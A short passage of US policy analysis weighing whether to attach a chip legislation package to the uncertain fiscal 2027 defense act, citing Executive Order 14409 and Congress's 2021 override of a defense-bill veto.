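The chip package is different because passing it takes nothing away from the FRONTIER Act. Delaying the package also carries risk for its supporters. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes unprecedented uncertainty about the fiscal 2027 defense act, mainly because of disputes over total spending and possible new military action against Iran. If the act fails, the chip bills will need a new legislative vehicle in the next Congress. They have support in both parties and would probably return, but their sponsors would have to repeat negotiations that took most of a year.

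Executive Order 14409 remains in force either way, so the practical question is whether Congress adds a reporting requirement to the next defense bill. Trump might object, but Congress has overridden him on a defense bill before. He vetoed the fiscal 2021 act in December 2020, and both chambers had voted to override the veto by January 1, 2021.
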